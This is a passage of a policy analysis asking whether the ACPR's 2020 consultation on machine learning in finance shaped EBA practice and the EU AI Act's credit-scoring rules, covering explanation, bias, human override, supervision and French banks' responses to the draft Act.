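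Like the ACPR, the EBA applied the existing policy to machine learning, but it was clearer about the consequences for models that update often. It expected such updates to be rare, because credit risk does not usually change quickly. Another industry *Response to discussion on machine learning for IRB models* had asked that only changes to the central calculation, not to the surrounding IT, count as model changes. The EBA has since revised its criteria for which changes are material, according to iason's *The EBA Streamlines Supervisory Approvals for IRB Model Changes* (2026). Material changes still need prior approval, while others require only notification.

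Neither the 2021 discussion paper nor the 2023 follow-up cites the ACPR, so their overlap with its work on challengers, explanation methods and model changes does not establish that the ACPR influenced them. Much of the overlap probably comes from banking rules and validation practices that both authorities already knew.

In July 2021 the German central bank, the Bundesbank (2021), and the financial supervisor BaFin published a consultation paper on machine learning in risk models. It described an ACPR paper that "centres on the explainability of ML" as noteworthy, alongside principles from the Dutch central bank. The description fits the ACPR's 2020 paper. The citation shows that German supervisors knew of the ACPR's work on explanation, but not that they adopted its audit method.

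## Did the consultation influence the AI Act's rules on credit scoring?

The ACPR's questionnaire had no question about regulation, but many respondents gave their views on it. Dupont reports that they wanted one European framework, with the same rules for all competitors. They also wanted legislators to build on existing law, which they thought already covered much of what the 2020 paper discussed, including data management and outsourcing. Insurers saw no need for an AI-specific law, because they thought their sector's rules were complete enough to cover AI. They asked only for work on how to apply those rules without creating legal uncertainty.

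Several respondents argued for technological neutrality, the principle that the law should treat an activity the same way whatever tools a firm uses. AI is usually one part of a larger system that the law already regulates. A program that gives investment advice, for example, must follow the EU's investment rules whether or not it uses machine learning. These respondents concluded that using AI should not by itself require a firm to explain more. Others preferred a risk-based approach across all sectors, partly because payment firms are not regulated in the same way as banks. Respondents also wanted governance effort to match the risk, with less for an internal support chatbot than for a system that grants loans.

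These wishes conflict. A cross-sector AI law, which the EU adopted, has to define AI and attach duties to it. A strictly neutral law would treat a machine-learning score and a traditional scorecard alike, so it would not need to define AI.

### What the Act requires of lenders

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) places its main duties on high-risk systems. Point 5(b) of Annex III includes systems meant to evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons or establish their credit score, except those used to detect financial fraud. It does not cover loans to companies. According to Recital 58, credit scoring systems are classed as high-risk because they determine people's access to money and to services such as housing and electricity, and may perpetuate discrimination.

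According to the same recital, models that banks and insurers use to calculate their capital requirements under EU law should not count as high-risk. This exemption may be narrower than the recital suggests, because a recital helps to interpret a law but cannot create an exception by itself, and the only exception in point 5(b) is for fraud detection. Because of the "use test" for internal ratings, a bank may also use a capital model in household lending, where the model would probably be high-risk.

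The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, from the deployer, which uses it. A bank that builds its own scoring model is both. The main duties are these:

- The provider manages the system's risks throughout its life, checks the data for quality and bias, and keeps technical documentation and automatic logs. It must also make the system accurate, robust and open to human oversight.
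- Before the system goes into service, the provider assesses its compliance and registers it in an EU database. Credit scoring does not require an outside certifier.
- The deployer monitors the system, assigns competent staff to oversee it and tells applicants that it is in use. Before first use, it assesses the system's effects on fundamental rights.
- Under Article 86, a person whom a decision seriously affects can ask the deployer for an explanation.

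The Act partly relies on existing rules, as some respondents wanted. A bank that complies with the governance rules in EU financial law automatically meets most of the Act's quality-management duty, as well as the deployer's duty to monitor the system. It still has to add the AI-specific parts, such as risk management and reporting serious incidents. In November 2025, the EBA compared the Act with EU banking and payments law and found no significant contradictions, although it expected banks to need some effort to combine the two.

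### Who supervises, and from when

Article 74(6) makes the national financial supervisor responsible for enforcing these duties when a financial institution uses a high-risk system in direct connection with its financial services. In France, that supervisor would be the ACPR. The government's September 2025 plan gave it the role, subject to legislation.

Under the AI Act, the supervisor can demand the documentation and training data, but it can demand the source code only if it needs the code to assess compliance and tests based on the data and documents have proved insufficient. The 2020 paper gave code a larger role in audits. The ACPR also has inspection powers under banking law, so the Act's limit need not restrict its audits of capital models.

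The duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), published in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for credit scoring and the other uses in Annex III. Its recitals cite delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

A system already in service before the new date is exempt until its design changes significantly, so it matters a great deal to banks whether retraining a model counts as such a change. The regulation also amended Article 77 so that bodies protecting fundamental rights can obtain documents through the supervisor. This partly answers Bertrand's objection that the ACPR had overlooked other regulators' needs, though the amendment concerns access to documents, not the content of explanations.

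The postponement does not cover Article 86, which applies from the general starting date of 2 August 2026. But its right to an explanation covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk start only in December 2027. A borrower probably cannot rely on Article 86 before then.

Consumers can get an explanation earlier under the EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026. When a lender assesses creditworthiness by automated processing of personal data, the consumer can ask for human intervention, including a clear explanation of the assessment and a review of the decision. Article 86 of the AI Act applies only where EU law does not already provide such a right, so in lending it may matter mostly for loans outside the directive, such as mortgages.

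### Explanations

Dupont and colleagues set their strictest requirements for solvency models. The AI Act nearly reverses these priorities by leaving those models outside its high-risk category and entitling refused borrowers to an explanation.

Under Article 86, the explanation must cover the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. In the ACPR's terms, this combines levels 1 and 2. In the earlier loan example, the customer would receive the bank's explanations at both levels, but not the full calculation.

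One respondent to the consultation came closer to Article 86 than the 2020 paper did. This respondent complained that the paper neglected the law, and pointed to a French rule that entitles people to learn how, and how far, an algorithm contributed to a public authority's decision about them. The respondent suggested treating the rule as good practice throughout the financial sector, including for loan refusals. This proposal clearly resembles Article 86, but the idea was already in French law, so the Commission did not need the consultation to find it.

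Another respondent thought level 4 might be appropriate for teams that validate regulatory capital scores, but not for every lending score, and recommended level 3 for ongoing internal control. The Act does not grade explanations, but its documentation requirements are compatible with this view. The provider must describe the system's general logic, main design choices and training data, which is more detail than a customer receives but less than a line-by-line reconstruction.

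### Bias

Respondents to the consultation looked for bias by checking whether their data were representative, using SHAP to see which variables most influenced a model's output, or comparing error rates between groups. To correct bias in data, they usually removed discriminatory variables or changed the sampling. Few had methods for correcting a model after training.

Several respondents warned against correcting models systematically, arguing that some socio-economic differences are real and that a firm must take them into account in its ordinary business. They therefore distinguished AI that deals with customers from predictive models. They thought predictive models didn't need correction as long as people understood what the variables meant and how much each one mattered.

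That condition is too weak for credit scoring. A model that does not use ethnic origin may still give weight to the applicant's postcode. Even if everyone at the bank understands that variable and its weight, the model may reject one ethnic group far more often than that group's repayment record justifies. The bank needs some information about ethnic origin to detect this, but respondents reported that they could test only for variables available to them, such as age and nationality, and not for those that data-protection law treats as sensitive.

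Article 10 of the Act does not include the general exemption for predictive models that the respondents favoured. The provider must examine its data for biases that are likely to harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and must take steps to detect, prevent and mitigate them. A bank need not erase every difference between groups. It may still refuse more applicants with low incomes, for example, if income predicts repayment and the effect is not unlawful discrimination. The respondents' argument about real differences is therefore still partly valid.

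The Act's original text let providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data in exceptional cases to detect and correct bias. The 2026 regulation moved this permission to a new Article 4a and extended it to deployers and to other AI systems. A bank that buys a score from a supplier can now use sensitive data to check the score for bias itself. It must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must also restrict access to the sensitive data, share them with no one else, and delete them once it has corrected the bias.

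Even with permission to use data on ethnic origin, a bank that has never recorded it would have to ask its customers or estimate it, and estimating adds errors. The Act also does not specify a measure of fairness. One respondent had wanted the ACPR and the data-protection authority to define such measures together, while accepting that no model can be entirely free of bias.

### Human override

Respondents disagreed about how much freedom employees should have to depart from a model's result. Some wanted staff to keep their own judgement and firms to encourage them to question the algorithm. Another saw this freedom as a source of risk, arguing that advisers in remote customer service judge a customer's risk no better than the model does and that, according to an analysis, their overrides led to greater risk-taking.

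Dupont gives no figures for that analysis, so the result is hard to interpret. Advisers who overrule refusals approve loans that the model rated as too risky, so more of these loans should be expected to default. It would be more useful to compare these borrowers' default rate with the rate the model predicted. A lower rate than predicted would mean that the advisers knew something that the model didn't take into account.

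Article 14 of the Act is closer to the view of the respondents who favoured human judgement. A provider must design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. The Act does not require them to override the system often, and a bank could still monitor overrides and retrain advisers whose overrides turn out badly.

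Dupont and colleagues described the same tendency in 2020 and recommended written rules for human validation. They also advised firms not to let employees write the explanation of an algorithm's result, because the stated reasons might then differ from the real ones. Article 14 does not include that safeguard. The 2020 paper and the Act are closer on human oversight than on explanation or bias, but both could draw on an earlier European text.

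### Is there a documented link?

The order of events leaves room for influence:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2019 | The Commission's expert group publishes ethics guidelines for AI |
| February 2020 | The Commission publishes its white paper on AI |
| June 2020 | The ACPR publishes its paper and opens the consultation |
| December 2020 | The ACPR publishes the results |
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the AI Act |
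| June 2024 | The EU adopts the Act |
| July 2026 | The EU postpones the high-risk duties |

The white paper gave healthcare, transport and energy as examples of high-risk sectors and did not include finance. The Commission added credit scoring to the high-risk list between the white paper and April 2021, the same period in which the ACPR held its consultation and published the results. This timing is the best argument for influence, but the content of the ACPR's work counts against it. Dupont and colleagues did not propose a special legal category for credit scoring, and many of their respondents wanted to avoid new rules.

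The 2019 guidelines from the EU's expert group explain much of the resemblance. They set seven requirements for trustworthy AI, including human oversight, transparency and non-discrimination. Dupont and colleagues reproduce the list and cite the guidelines, so the documented influence here is the expert group's on the ACPR. Recital 27 of the Act also refers to the guidelines. The ACPR and the EU's legislators could therefore have arrived at similar principles without any contact between them.

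Neither the Act nor the 2026 regulation mentions the ACPR. This is weak evidence against influence, because EU laws rarely cite the national papers that helped shape them. The impact assessment that accompanied the Commission's proposal is more likely to acknowledge the ACPR's work, since such documents cite studies and consultation responses. It is unclear whether the assessment draws on that work. Without a citation there or in another preparatory document, the only evidence for influence is the timing of the ACPR's work and its resemblance to the EU rules.

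### The French banks' reply to the draft Act

French banks could also give the Commission their views without going through the ACPR. In July 2021, AI experts from BNP Paribas, La Banque Postale and Société Générale answered the Commission's consultation on the draft Act through an industry association. At about the same time, Société Générale was taking part in the ACPR's Tech Sprint.

Their reply, Hub France IA's *Questions sur la proposition de la Commission européenne* (2021), supports regulation and a risk-based approach. The experts wrote that the banks' existing audits already covered some of the proposed measures. But they considered many of the requirements unworkable and preferred principles that each firm could fit into its own organisation. They estimated that implementation would cost €60,000 to €100,000, compared with about €6,000 for obtaining the compliance label, but did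 not show their calculation.

Several of the experts' objections concerned credit scoring. The draft's definition of AI included older statistical and rule-based methods, and the experts asked whether a solvency calculation in a spreadsheet would count as AI. They also asked whether the rules covered the monitoring of existing loans as well as new lending, and how they applied to sole traders. They thought it unrealistic to keep a full history of data and models for 20 million customers. They added that banks already had a demanding validation process for credit scores, though it was lighter than the one the Commission proposed.

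The draft required data to be free of errors, but the experts pointed out that every dataset contains some. They also wanted to limit the search for bias to the variables that data-protection law treats as sensitive. Firms had reported in the ACPR's consultation that they could not test these variables, so banks would have had very little left to examine if both positions had prevailed.

Some of the final wording is closer to what the bank experts wanted:

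- They asked for a clearer definition of "substantial modification", because they feared that every retraining would require a new compliance assessment. The final definition excludes changes that the provider planned for in the original assessment, as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. The draft already had a similar rule for systems that continue to learn, but not in the definition itself.
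- They objected to the demand for error-free data. The Act requires data to be free of errors only "to the best extent possible".
- They asked for an explicit exclusion of systems that fight fraud and money laundering. The Act's credit-scoring category excludes fraud detection.

They wanted to restrict the definition of AI to machine learning, but the Act's final definition covers any machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. Point 5(b) also does not explicitly answer their questions about sole traders and the monitoring of existing loans. The Commission could settle these questions in the guidelines required by Article 6(5), which must give practical examples of high-risk and non-high-risk systems. The 2026 regulation did not postpone that requirement.

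The reply mentions the interest of "national regulators" in machine learning but does not name the ACPR or cite its consultation, so it is not evidence that the ACPR's work reached the Commission through the banks. It also does not show that the three banks caused the changes they had requested, since lenders and software companies across Europe had reason to ask for the same changes.
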